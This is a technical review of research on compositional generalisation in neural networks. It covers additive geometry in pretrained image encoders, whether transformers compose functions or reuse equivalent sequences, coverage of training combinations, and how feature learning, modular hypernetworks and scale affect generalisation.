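The 2025 proof needs two small corrections. It states that the equations have a unique solution, but adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves all the sums unchanged. The 2026 paper shows that the solution is unique if each factor's vectors must average to zero. The 2025 proof also treats the colour and shape directions as perpendicular, which does not follow from independence. The conclusion still holds if the projection onto the colour directions is taken parallel to the shape directions.

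The two theorems are therefore compatible. Additive structure makes a correct classifier possible, and right angles ensure that gradient descent finds it from any allowed training set. In the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues argue that only the result about gradient descent matters in practice, because people usually train readouts that way. The other method is still reasonable for someone with a frozen encoder and few labelled combinations.

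A 2025 experiment used four pretrained encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, with two training combinations per value. In every dataset, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one factor, but no encoder was perfect on every factor. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2 did best on properties such as shape, scale and orientation.

The independence assumption is often unrealistic for factors whose values have a natural order. In the 2026 measurements, one dimension captured at least 95% of the variation between the six sizes in dSprites, whereas full independence would require five. This mismatch may be harmless, since a linear readout can distinguish values along a line. According to the 2025 paper, the assumption can probably be relaxed.

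### Measurements on pretrained encoders

The 2026 paper also measures how closely existing encoders match the predicted geometry. It covers nearly 30 models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions, while DINO learns from images alone. The main datasets are dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, which shows rendered animals against different backgrounds. Most factors in these datasets have more than two values, so the measurements use a natural extension of the theorem, but the paper does not prove this extension.

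As in their 2025 experiments, the researchers estimated a vector for each value and used R² to score how well sums of these vectors matched the encoders' output. R² was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the pretrained encoders, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an encoder with random weights. Additive structure is therefore present but far from complete.

Before computing these scores, the researchers kept only the directions that linear readouts use and rescaled the vectors so that every direction varied equally, which prevents one dominant factor from inflating the result. In an artificial example whose vectors contained no information about one of two factors, rescaling reduced R² from 0.991 to 0.564. So a score around 0.5 can mean that the sum fits some directions very well and others hardly at all.

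The part of the representations that the sums did not explain was spread over many directions, and Uselis and colleagues conclude that it has no particular structure. But a code with a separate unit for every combination of factors would leave the same kind of residue, so these encoders may also represent specific combinations.

The researchers again used the cosine to measure angles, but took its absolute value. It averaged about 0.09 to 0.12 between values of different factors, compared with 0.32 in the random encoder, and about 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same factor. Training evidently brings the factors closer to right angles. They are still further from perpendicular than random directions would be: in 768 dimensions, the size of several of these encoders' vectors, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Small deviations can also matter, as the example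 with sides of unequal length showed.

Encoders with a higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. This held on all three datasets and for training sets containing from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. It also held with CLIP-style text prompts as readouts, including on a dataset of unusual adjective-noun pairings. On dSprites and MPI3D, the relation flattened as accuracy approached its maximum.

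This correlation doesn't show that the geometry causes the success. The encoders range from about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters and differ in their training data and objectives. A larger model trained on more varied images might have a more additive representation and better accuracy without the first causing the second. The two measurements are also not fully independent. R² is computed within the directions that the trained readouts use, so poor readouts could lower both scores.

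A better test would change the geometry of a single encoder. Multiplying all its vectors by an invertible matrix preserves the information and any additive structure but changes the angles. If the theory is right, this should make readouts trained by gradient descent on a limited set of combinations do worse on new combinations, but affect the equation-solving method much less.

The theorem also does not predict that training will produce this geometry. It assumes a fixed encoder whose readouts can be retrained on many different sets of combinations, whereas developers usually train an encoder once on a single dataset. In synthetic experiments, however, Uselis and colleagues found that additive and perpendicular structure emerged under standard classification losses, especially with many factors. Both properties also became stronger in their 2025 experiments as training included more combinations.

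### Which geometry suits which task

These results seem to contradict the kernel theory only because the same term refers to different tasks. Uselis and colleagues conclude that compositional generalisation requires an additive representation, but their 2026 theorem covers only naming factors, which the paper describes as a specific subclass of compositional tasks. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that a linear readout of a purely additive code cannot compute context dependence, a compositional task that the theorem does not cover.

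Naming a factor is the simplest additive task, because the right answer depends only on that factor's value. In this task, any similarity that comes from whole combinations of values only adds a memorisation leak.

Context dependence also requires the representation to encode pairs of a context and a feature value, which the multi-hot code does not do. Adding dimensions or changing the angles between directions cannot supply these pairs, because a linear readout of any additive representation only adds up one fixed number per value.

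The multi-hot code is both additive and perpendicular. This suits it to picking out red things but not to CD-3, the version of the context-dependence task with the largest gap in its training data. So the best geometry depends on the task, and a high R² for additive structure predicts success only on tasks that resemble naming the factors.

One model can still do both, because different layers can have different geometries. Uselis and colleagues treat any nonlinear layers before the final readout as part of the encoder, so their conditions apply to the vectors the readout receives, not to earlier layers. A network could therefore read single factors from an additive layer and use later layers to form the pairs that context dependence requires. The three random layers with a squared ReLU formed such pairs for CD-3.

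## Whether transformers compose functions or reuse ones they have seen

Most of the tasks so far combined properties of a single input, such as its colour and shape. Functions can also be combined, by using the output of one as the input to another. The order then usually matters, and later steps depend on results that do not appear in the original input. A model that answers correctly for a new sequence of functions may have applied each function in turn, or it may have matched the sequence to a familiar one that produces the same output.

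In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, compose functions or reuse ones they have seen. Their models received a list of function names and some random letters, and had to apply the functions to the letters. The functions were simple text operations, including *sort* (put the letters in alphabetical order), *filter* (keep only the vowels) and *shift* (replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet). After training the models on some sequences of functions, the researchers tested them on new sequences.

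### Sequences that compute the same function

The table shows what four sequences do to the letters of "poetic".

| Sequence | After the first function | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, then filter | ceiopt | eio |
| Filter, then sort | oei | eio |
| Shift, then filter | qpfujd | u |
| Filter, then shift | oei | pfj |

An *answer-only* model trains on the final result alone, while a *step-by-step* model also trains to write out the result of each earlier function.

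Sorting and then filtering gives the same result as filtering and then sorting. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences *composition-equivalent* if they produce the same output for every input under consideration. If training includes one order of sort and filter, a model already computes the right function for the other order and only has to link a new sequence of names to it. The two orders of shift and filter give different results, so training on one does not teach the model the function for the other.

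To study sequences without equivalences, the researchers replaced the text operations with six random lookup tables, each of which turns every letter into a different one. Six tables can be applied in 720 orders, but there are about 4 × 10²⁶ one-to-one tables for 26 letters, so two orders are very unlikely to compute the same function. The researchers compared the sequences on 1,000 random strings and found no duplicates.

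The transformers had three layers and were trained on 80% of the possible sequences. Answer-only models were right 90 to 100% of the time on familiar sequences with new letters, but scored 0% on new sequences at every length from two to six tables. Step-by-step models were almost perfect on the same new sequences. Transformers with 12 layers gave similar results.

Adding a function that does nothing made the answer-only models almost perfect too. Six tables and this extra function can be arranged in 5,040 orders, but these compute only 720 different functions, because the extra one can go in any of seven places. If a random 80% of the orders are used for training, a test sequence has on average 4.8 equivalents in the training set, meaning sequences that compute the same function, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 16,000. Pruthi and colleagues found that models needed to train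 on four or five equivalents to handle the remaining ones, which is about what a random split provides.

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had already found a large gap between step-by-step and answer-only training. With five tables applied in a row, a transformer trained step by step generalised to all 3,125 possible sequences after training on about 100, while one trained to give only the answer failed even after training on 2,000.

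Ramesh and colleagues suggest that an answer-only model struggles because it has to do the whole computation in a single pass through its layers. To apply table F and then table G, it needs F in an earlier layer than G. To apply them in the reverse order, it needs another copy of F in a layer after G. A step-by-step model passes through its layers again for each result, so it can reuse the same copy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each table in that experiment had a fixed place in the sequence. They also prove that a transformer with one layer per step could solve the task in a single pass, though gradient descent evidently didn't find that solution.

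### Varying the overlap between training and test

Two different sequences of text operations often give the same output on some inputs but not on others. Pruthi and colleagues compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 inputs, linked the pairs whose outputs matched on at least 1% of them, and treated each set of linked sequences as a group. They then varied how many groups had members in both training and test. The accuracy of answer-only models rose unevenly, from almost nothing with no groups shared to about 10% with half shared and roughly 80% with all shared.

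The result depends on how much agreement counts as equivalence:

| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Accuracy, no groups shared | Accuracy, all groups shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

Under the strictest definition, two sequences that agree on 90% of inputs can fall into different groups. A split with no shared groups therefore still contains many near-duplicates, and a model that reuses them scores 84%. A benchmark that removes only exact duplicates would greatly overestimate how well such a model composes.

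The 4% in the first row may have a second cause. In the examples that Pruthi and colleagues show, sequences in the same group tend to end with the same functions, so withholding a whole group may also remove a particular ending from training, which can itself hurt accuracy. The 0% on lookup tables is cleaner evidence because those splits were random.

Equivalences can also mislead step-by-step models. These models sometimes gave the right final answer on the text operations after writing wrong intermediate results, but on the lookup tables without equivalences, their final answer was right only when every step was right.

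### Evidence that answer-only models can compose

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that answer-only models fail on sequences that compute a new function. This conclusion fits their experiments but is too strong as a general rule.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, designed a test in which reusing and composing give different answers. Four symbols stood for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8, and each input applied two of them to a number. They trained the model on correct answers for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs. For "subtract 2, then subtract 8", they trained it to subtract 6 instead of the correct 10, and they left the reverse order out of training.

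The two orders of the pair should be equivalent, so a model that reuses what it learned for one order will subtract 6 for the other. A model that composes the two functions will subtract 10, which no training pair did. Transformers that started with small weights subtracted 10, and those that started with larger weights subtracted 6. The vectors for the numbers also lay roughly in numerical order in the models that composed, but showed no clear order in the models that reused.

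The task is easy in a sense, because the total change is a sum of one number per symbol, as in the additive tasks in the kernel theory. In a different kind of example, Ramesh and colleagues paired 25 lookup tables with 25 ways of rearranging the positions in a string. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, an answer-only transformer generalised to all of them.

Each of these pairs computes a different function. The output for a string of identical letters shows which table a pair uses, and the output for a string of different letters then shows the rearrangement. The model must therefore have computed many functions it had never seen. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this worked because a table changes the letters' identities and a rearrangement changes their positions. The two functions then act on separate factors, much like floor colour and wall colour in the image experiments.

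In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a "coverage principle" for what a model can infer by substitution. Two input fragments count as interchangeable if they have led to the same output in at least *k* shared contexts and different outputs in none. Suppose the fragments AB and CD give the same output when followed by E. If training also includes ABF, a model can infer the output for CDF by substituting AB for CD. Inputs a model can reach from the training data by such substitutions are *covered*.

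Their main task was to compute f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ were random tables. In the standard set-up, each input had 50 possible values. A transformer that gave only the answer never did better than chance outside the covered region. Inside it, accuracy increased with the number of shared contexts. With about 20,000 training examples, the model was almost perfect on new combinations of familiar steps.

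Because the tables were random, the model had to use the result of f₁, which never appeared in the training data. The network's vectors for fragments with the same intermediate result clustered together, and causal tests confirmed that the model relied on these clusters. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) likewise found that small transformers use the same internal addition module whether a problem gives the numbers directly or through variables.

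Chang and colleagues' task is closely related to applying two lookup tables in a row, with x₂ and x₃ as the names of the tables. Pruthi and colleagues used only six tables, each at most once in a sequence, and withheld whole pairs of tables, so two fragments could share at most three contexts. Their models therefore had much less evidence than Chang and colleagues' models, which may partly explain the 0% on two tables. A lack of evidence explains Ramesh and colleagues' failure with 2,000 training sequences less well, although five steps are also harder to learn than two.

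When x₂ also affected the second step directly, Chang and colleagues' answer-only models failed after the usual training, even when it included nearly all the possible combinations. In that case, two fragments with the same intermediate result are interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. The models formed a separate cluster for each value of x₂ instead of one for each intermediate result.

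Training on intermediate steps helped but did not solve the problem. On a chain of three random tables, the number of examples needed grew roughly as n^1.76 instead of n^2.58, where *n* is the number of possible values for each input. A model may not need a label for every step. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers long computations that apply the same rule at each step. It proves that if a learner can choose which intermediate results to see, the number it needs grows more slowly than any power of the computation's length.

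Hiding intermediate results can even help transformers generalise. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers to predict how actions change the state of a simple world. Some actions undo others, so a model could work out certain missing transitions from their opposites. Models trained on one action at a time did not do this. Models trained on two actions in a row, without seeing the state in between, predicted at least 93% of the missing transitions correctly. But neither kind of training taught the models that repeating certain actions several times returns the world to its starting state.

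### Coverage of positions and neighbouring pairs

Step-by-step models avoid many of these difficulties, but they still depend on which sequences are in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues measure two aspects of this. *Position-wise coverage shift* compares how often each function occurs at each position in training and in the test. *Pairwise coverage shift* does the same for functions that directly follow each other. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

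shift = sum of p(test) × ln(p(test) / p(training))

The position-wise version is an average over positions. For example, take three functions A, B and C, with the orders ABC, ACB, BAC and CBA in training and BCA and CAB in the test. B and C each come first in half of the test sequences but only a quarter of the training sequences. The shift for the first position is therefore

½ × ln(½ / ¼) + ½ × ln(½ / ¼) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

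The other two positions give the same value, so the average is also 0.69. For the pairwise version, the neighbouring pairs in the test are BC, CA, CA and AB. CA never occurs in training, so the formula divides by zero and the shift is infinite.

Pruthi and colleagues gradually increased the position-wise shift by favouring some functions at each position in training and the others in the test. At the strongest setting, the favoured functions had 220 times the sampling weight of the rest. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the shift increased, even for step-by-step models. Stronger bias also reduced the number of different sequences in the data, from 360 to 50, so the researchers ran a control with equally few sequences but no shift. They found that having fewer sequences accounted for part of the decline on the text operations but almost none of it on the lookup tables.

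Pairwise shift also reduced accuracy on the text operations. It did little harm on the lookup tables until some pairs were missing from training altogether.

*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even clearer difference between positions and pairs. A model sees strings of 0s and 1s and has to say whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. It infers the secret positions from worked examples in the prompt. A step-by-step model writes a running result after each secret position. With 15 bits and seven secret positions, there are 6,435 possible tasks, and training on about 122 of them gave more than 95% accuracy on the others.

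Their theory explains how so few can be enough. Suppose a task consists of *T* steps with *D* choices at each, which gives D^T possible tasks. If training uses *n* random tasks, the chance that a given choice never occurs at a given step is at most e^(−n/D). There are *D* × *T* such choices, so the expected number that training misses is at most

D × T × e^(−n/D)

Setting *n* to D × ln(100 × D × T) reduces this to 0.01. The number of training tasks needed thus depends mainly on *D* and hardly on *T*, provided the learner can identify each step separately.

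This argument requires training to include each choice at every step where the test needs it. The researchers tested this requirement with ten bits and three secret positions. When they removed all tasks whose second secret position was 5 from training, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing, even though 100 of the 120 tasks remained, some with 5 as the first or third secret position. When they removed all tasks that used both 4 and 6, accuracy on the missing tasks was 96.2%. Each step here needs only the running result and one new bit, so the model doesn't need to learn anything about particular pairs. Missing pairs mattered much more in Wang and colleagues' robot tasks, so the coverage a model needs depends on the task.

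Learning each function separately is usually not enough for a transformer to compose them. Ramesh and colleagues found that their step-by-step transformers did not learn to compose when trained only on single functions. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on individual text-processing commands and then on chains of some of them. The model did worse on new chains containing commands it had only seen alone.

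*Reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for correct answers it finds by itself, does not reliably fill this gap. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned to solve problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning only if its earlier training had included some two-part problems. The paper notes that other researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach composition to models that already had the individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills does not reliably improve performance on composed tasks.

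### Checks on pretrained language models

Pruthi and colleagues repeated part of their work with two pretrained models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on the text operations and again found that accuracy rose with the share of equivalent sequences in the training data.

The researchers tested whether Llama 3 8B could predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems with several solutions each. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. For none, five or all nine of these problems, they added four of the six solutions to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the remaining solutions improved substantially for the problems they had added, but only slightly for the others. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model had not simply linked names to outputs.

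This agrees with the controlled experiments but does not isolate the cause. Solutions to the same problem can share code or use different libraries, and they are not different orderings of a fixed set of functions. Training on four solutions also gives the model practice with that problem's inputs and outputs. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that composition equivalence may not be the only explanation. Both models are small by current standards, so the results are little evidence of how often the strongest systems rely on equivalences.

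### New in form or new in function

Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a test sequence as new only if it computes a function that no training sequence computes. This is the better standard for judging whether a model composes. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, each of the five positions could hold any of the same four tables or a do-nothing step. The 3,125 possible sequences computed only 1,365 different functions, so counting unseen sequences would greatly exaggerate how much was new.

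Keysers and colleagues proposed a widely used measure of new combinations in 2020, but it cannot show whether a test requires functions that were absent from training. Moisio and colleagues explain that the measure identifies test sets with familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations, but compares only inputs with inputs or outputs with outputs. Two sequences that look different can therefore count as different combinations even if they call for the same function.

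Defining novelty by function also has problems. Two sequences can be equivalent for some inputs but not others. For example, joining two strings gives the same result as listing their distinct letters unless a letter repeats. The definition also ignores whether the training data contain enough information to work out the new function. According to Moisio and colleagues, Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a test is fair only if the training data include each intermediate function with every kind of argument it will receive. Moisio and colleagues consider this too strict, because a model could reasonably generalise from less complete data.

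Recognising that two differently written instructions are equivalent helps a model give correct answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle new combinations. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) examined a transformer that learns the rules of a small artificial language from a few examples. The transformer scored 95.2% on a benchmark of 200 new languages, but for 178 of them, the same set of rule forms had already occurred together in training with different symbols. In a more direct test, it applied each of two rules correctly on its own but failed when it had to apply one to the result of the other, so the failure must have come from combining them.

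## Whether feature learning, architecture or scale removes the dependence

Most of the limits in the earlier sections come from theorems about fixed representations or from experiments on small networks, so they might not apply to a network that learns its own features, has a better architecture or is much larger. Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other learning mechanisms can overcome the additive limit, and they did not test their theory on large language models.

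### How learned features solve an equivalence task

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested what feature learning adds by training networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and varying the size of the initial weights. Large initial weights kept the networks close to the lazy regime, while weights a million times smaller made them learn features. The task was transitive equivalence, in which a model judges whether two items belong to the same hidden group. The lazy networks failed on new pairs, as the theorem predicts, but the feature-learning networks judged them correctly.

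An idealised version with four hidden units shows how this is possible. Items A, B and C form one group, and D, E and F form the other. Each unit adds a weight for the first item to a weight for the second, then replaces a negative sum with zero. Unit 1 has a weight of 1 for A, B and C and −1 for D, E and F, in both positions. Unit 2's weights have the opposite signs. Unit 3 uses unit 1's weights for the first item and unit 2's for the second, and unit 4 does the reverse. The output is half the sum of units 1 and 2, minus half the sum of units 3 and 4.

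| Pair | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (same) |
| D and F | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 (same) |
| A and F | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 (different) |
| D and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 (different) |

An item's weights depend only on its group, so the answer is right for every pair, including pairs absent from training. Replacing negative totals with zero is essential because the output would otherwise be a sum of one number per item, which cannot solve this task.

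A wide lazy network could represent the same solution, but training finds a different one. Gradient descent on a kernel model keeps the readout weights small. Lippl and Stachenfeld explain that feature-learning networks tend to keep the weights of both layers small, which favours a few units that each serve many training pairs.

A rough calculation shows why. Enlarging one layer's weights and shrinking the other's by the same factor leaves a unit's output unchanged, so a unit with output weight *a* and an input weight vector of length *L* has a smallest possible sum of squared weights of 2 × |*a*| × *L*. Each of the four units has twelve input weights of 1 or −1 and an output weight of size ½, which gives a minimum of about 3.5 per unit, or 13.9 for all four. A unit that responds to only one training pair has a minimum of at least 1.4, so memorising ten or more pairs with separate units requires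 a larger sum than sharing four units. In the trained networks, each unit did have identical weights for items in the same group.

*The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, presents this result as evidence that representation learning can overcome the limits of fixed representations. But geometry still mattered when the inputs were pairs of handwritten digits instead of abstract items. Convolutional networks did not generalise to new pairs at all when the two digits lay on top of each other. They generalised better when the digits were further apart, which makes it easier for a network to represent each digit separately.

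### Where learned features were not enough

On symbolic addition, feature learning helped with some training sets but not others. The same type of ReLU network gave exact answers after training on every pair containing −4 or 4, but after training only on pairs containing 0, its answers were still too small and roughly proportional to the correct totals. In deeper networks, this relation was slightly S-shaped.

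A likely reason is the range of answers in training. Pairs containing 0 have totals from −4 to 4, so the network has to extrapolate to reach 8, whereas pairs containing −4 or 4 cover totals from −8 to 8.

The ReLU networks learned features and succeeded on CD-1 and CD-2, but they also failed on CD-3, the most misleading version of context dependence. The CD-3 training data leave out every case that contradicts the majority rule, so even a network that learns new features has no example that distinguishes the right rule from the majority rule. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the networks trained on CD-3 were perfectly additive and relied on the context, like the kernel models that failed.

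The larger image networks in the earlier tests also changed their representations during training, and they had the same two weaknesses. Networks that learn features are therefore not strictly limited to additive tasks, but the training set still influences their generalisation.

### What a modular design guarantees

Another way to avoid these failures is to restrict what a network can compute. A network that can only add up one number per value will answer new combinations correctly in any additive task, provided that the training combinations connect all the values. But it cannot fit the training data for context dependence or transitive equivalence. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe this limitation as a general drawback of such guarantees, including the one that Wiedemer and colleagues proved for a known combining function.

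Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved a guarantee for a more flexible design, the *hypernetwork*. This is a network that generates the weights of another network. It stores several modules, each a full set of weights, and mixes a few of them for each task:

W = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M

Here Θ₁ to Θ_M are the modules and z₁ to z_M are their amounts. A "teacher" hypernetwork generates the tasks. A "student" of the same form is trained only on the inputs and outputs for each task, so it has to learn both the modules and the amounts.

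The guarantee requires every module to occur in training. It also requires *connected support*, which means that the training combinations must link all the modules together, as with the colours and shapes on the grid. In Schug and colleagues' six-module example, the training tasks mix modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6. A student can fit all of these tasks perfectly and still fail on a mixture of 1 and 6.

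A student network can get every training task right and still fail on a new combination of modules. In a small example, a network has two hidden ReLU units that receive the same input, and it adds their outputs. Modules 1 and 6 each give the units weights of 1 and −1. Adding the two modules gives weights of 2 and −2, so an input of 1 produces an output of 2. The order of the hidden units doesn't affect a network's output, so a student might store modules 4, 5 and 6 in the opposite order, which turns module 6 into −1 and 1. The student still gets every training task right, because none of them combines modules 1 to 3 with modules 4 to 6. But modules 1 and 6 now add up to weights of 0 and 0, so the output is 0 instead of 2. Adding training tasks that combine modules 3 and 4 rules out this solution.

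With those tasks included, a student that perfectly fits three random mixtures of each of the five pairs, 15 tasks in all, will in theory almost surely handle any mixture of the six modules. The number of tasks required grows in proportion to the number of modules, far more slowly than the number of possible combinations. The theorem assumes unlimited data for each task and a student with the same dimensions as the teacher.

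In experiments with finite data, hypernetworks did well on held-out mixtures. ANIL and MAML, two standard methods for learning new tasks from a few examples, did not, because they have no separate modules to recombine. But the hypernetworks' advantage depended on the training tasks. When one module was missing from training, they did worse than ANIL and MAML. They also generalised poorly when each training task used only one module, since such tasks never connect the modules. In a grid world where an agent had to reach an object and perform an action on it, withholding a quarter of the goal locations hurt the hypernetworks more than the other methods.

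Schug and colleagues also found that a student somewhat larger than the teacher learned better, but one with more than eight times the hidden units or twice the modules recovered the teacher's modules less accurately when the training tasks were discrete. Accuracy fell when test tasks mixed more modules than any training task had. The theorem applies to a student that fits the data perfectly, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find one.

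### Whether modules specialise

Jarvis and colleagues show how many fewer training objects a module needs if it receives exactly the right part of the problem. In their example, three features with two values each, such as size, shape and colour, give eight objects, each with its own label. A linear network that learns everything together needs all eight objects, because each label is unrelated to the others. A module that handles only the three features needs three objects whose feature lists are linearly independent. Of the 56 ways to choose three objects, 32 meet this condition, so a random choice succeeds 57% of the time. Four random objects include three that meet it 91% of the time.

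The saving disappears if the module also receives the labels, so a designer has to know where to divide the problem. According to Jarvis and colleagues, Bahdanau and colleagues found in 2019 that modular networks did not specialise without strong additional constraints.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) tested a case where the right way to divide the task into modules was known. They trained image classifiers on clean images and on images with one of six corruptions, such as blur, noise or rotation, then tested them on 160 combinations of two to six corruptions. A design that used a separate module to undo each corruption, applying the relevant modules one after another, consistently outperformed ordinary networks. Training a network to produce similar representations for clean and corrupted versions of an image helped only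 slightly. This is good evidence that suitable modules can help even when training contains no combinations. However, the modular network needed a list of the corruptions in each test image, and the ordinary networks did not have this information.

Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz designed TPR-Attention with built-in operations instead of modules for particular tasks. It can look up a stored object by one property, extract another property, transform that property and attach it to a new object. They tested it on a version of Montero and colleagues' task, in which a model gives one object a property of another. They withheld red squares, squares in one half of the picture, and large objects in one half of the picture.

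The advantage on red squares held in all three cases that Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz tested: when the first object was a new combination, when the second object was, and when only the correct output was. Their test with interacting factors was easier than one with real images would be, because they created the interaction by adding a component that mixed two factors, such as shape and colour, to their hand-written code. With a real image, a network would have to extract the interacting factors from the pixels. They also warn that the advantage may not persist in networks with several layers.

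Hypernetworks can fail to generalise outside such controlled settings. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested them on ARC-1D, a set of puzzles about transforming a row of coloured cells. Given a few solved examples, the hypernetworks generated weights that worked well for familiar transformations, but almost none of their answers were exactly right on unseen compositions of transformations. Providing the task's identity improved performance on familiar tasks but made transfer worse.

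### What scaling changes

Redhardt and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network can generalise compositionally without built-in modules if it is large enough and trains on enough tasks. They generated tasks with the same type of teacher as Schug and colleagues, which combined up to *K* of *M* modules. The student was a fully connected network, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, and received a description of the task along with each input.

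The number of training tasks needed for an R² above 0.95 on held-out tasks grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks generalised better, even though they had more capacity to memorise. Transformers needed fewer tasks than fully connected networks, so architecture still affected how much data was needed.

Their theorem shows that a network of modest size can represent the general solution. The network first has to mix the modules, which takes a number of neurons proportional to *M*. It then has to multiply the mixed weights by the input, which it can do with the identity

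xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

A ReLU network can approximate a square with straight segments. With *n* equal segments between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1/(4*n*²), or 0.0025 for ten segments. For a given accuracy, doubling the number of modules, *M*, from 16 to 32 at most roughly doubles the number of neurons. But the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960, so memorising every combination takes much more capacity than learning the general solution. This may explain why larger task families favoured generalisation, but the theorem does not prove that gradient descent will find the general solution.

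The form of the task description mattered surprisingly little. These results are for 16 modules, with up to three per task. The middle column shows how well a linear readout could recover the modules from the description itself.

| Task description | Modules recovered from the description (R²) | R² on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of each module, listed separately | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same list, rotated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
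| An instruction in words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The list, scrambled by an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| The list, with intervals of values rearranged | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Worked examples of the task | −0.23 | 0.97 |

Networks could generalise without receiving separate factors, although some of the scrambled descriptions needed larger networks. Receiving separate factors also did not guarantee generalisation. In networks that generalised poorly, Redhardt and colleagues could recover the modules less accurately from the later layers, even when the input had listed each module separately. The image generators similarly received separate coordinates and then mixed them.

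### Why the results on scale do not conflict

Generalisation still depended on the choice of training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues kept the number of modules fixed and compared different ways of choosing the tasks. Generalisation suffered if one module never occurred in training, if the modules formed two groups that were never combined, or if some modules occurred in only one training task each. Making a few modules especially common did no harm, so the problem was too little training on the rare modules, not the imbalance itself.

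Like Redhardt and colleagues, Uselis and colleagues found that more combinations help. Their conclusions about scale seem to disagree because the two groups scaled different things. Uselis and colleagues added images while keeping the combinations fixed, and concluded that more data alone does not produce compositional generalisation. Redhardt and colleagues sampled new inputs throughout training and increased the number of tasks, which are the combinations in their experiments. Their paper originally had a stronger title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (2025), but the published version says only that scaling "can" do so.

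Even when the share of combinations used for training stays constant, their number can change greatly. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a simulated robot on a third of all possible three-word commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, that third was 60 commands, or about ten for each verb, and the robot succeeded on 85.1% of new commands. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it was 16 commands, or about four for each verb, and the robot succeeded on only 29% of new commands. The robot did equally well in both cases on the commands it had trained on.

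The effect of model size also depends on the training data. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, larger networks reached the general solution more easily when the training data included enough varied tasks. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on hair colour, the training images contained a misleading cue, and the largest networks relied on it most.

### Evidence from large generative models

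Redhardt and colleagues also examined four text-to-image models, FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion. The prompts combined familiar things in unusual ways, such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. A vision-language model judged whether each image contained the right parts. The models did better on prompt types whose parts a linear readout could recover from the models' internal activity. This relation explained 49% to 76% of the variation in success across prompt types, depending on the model.

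This agrees with the results from small networks, but it is weaker evidence about new combinations because the researchers did not control which combinations the models had trained on. Some successes may be on combinations the models had already seen. Difficult prompts could also lower both measures without one causing the other.

Older studies of language models found that scale helped unevenly. *-CFQ* (2020) tested models that translate questions into database queries. New combinations remained difficult at every training size, although more training data kept reducing errors. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) reports that when Qiu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained language models, larger models did no better on new combinations and sometimes did worse. Larger models did better when they instead learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned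 models still outperformed them.

Pretraining can be more useful than a specialised design. Schug and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Furrer and colleagues in which pretrained language models outperformed many architectures built for compositional tasks. In October 2025, Redhardt and colleagues cited nine papers from 2023 to 2025 as evidence that large models often have a performance gap on composed tasks that scaling does not close. Those papers tested earlier generations of models, so they do not show that current models still have the gap.

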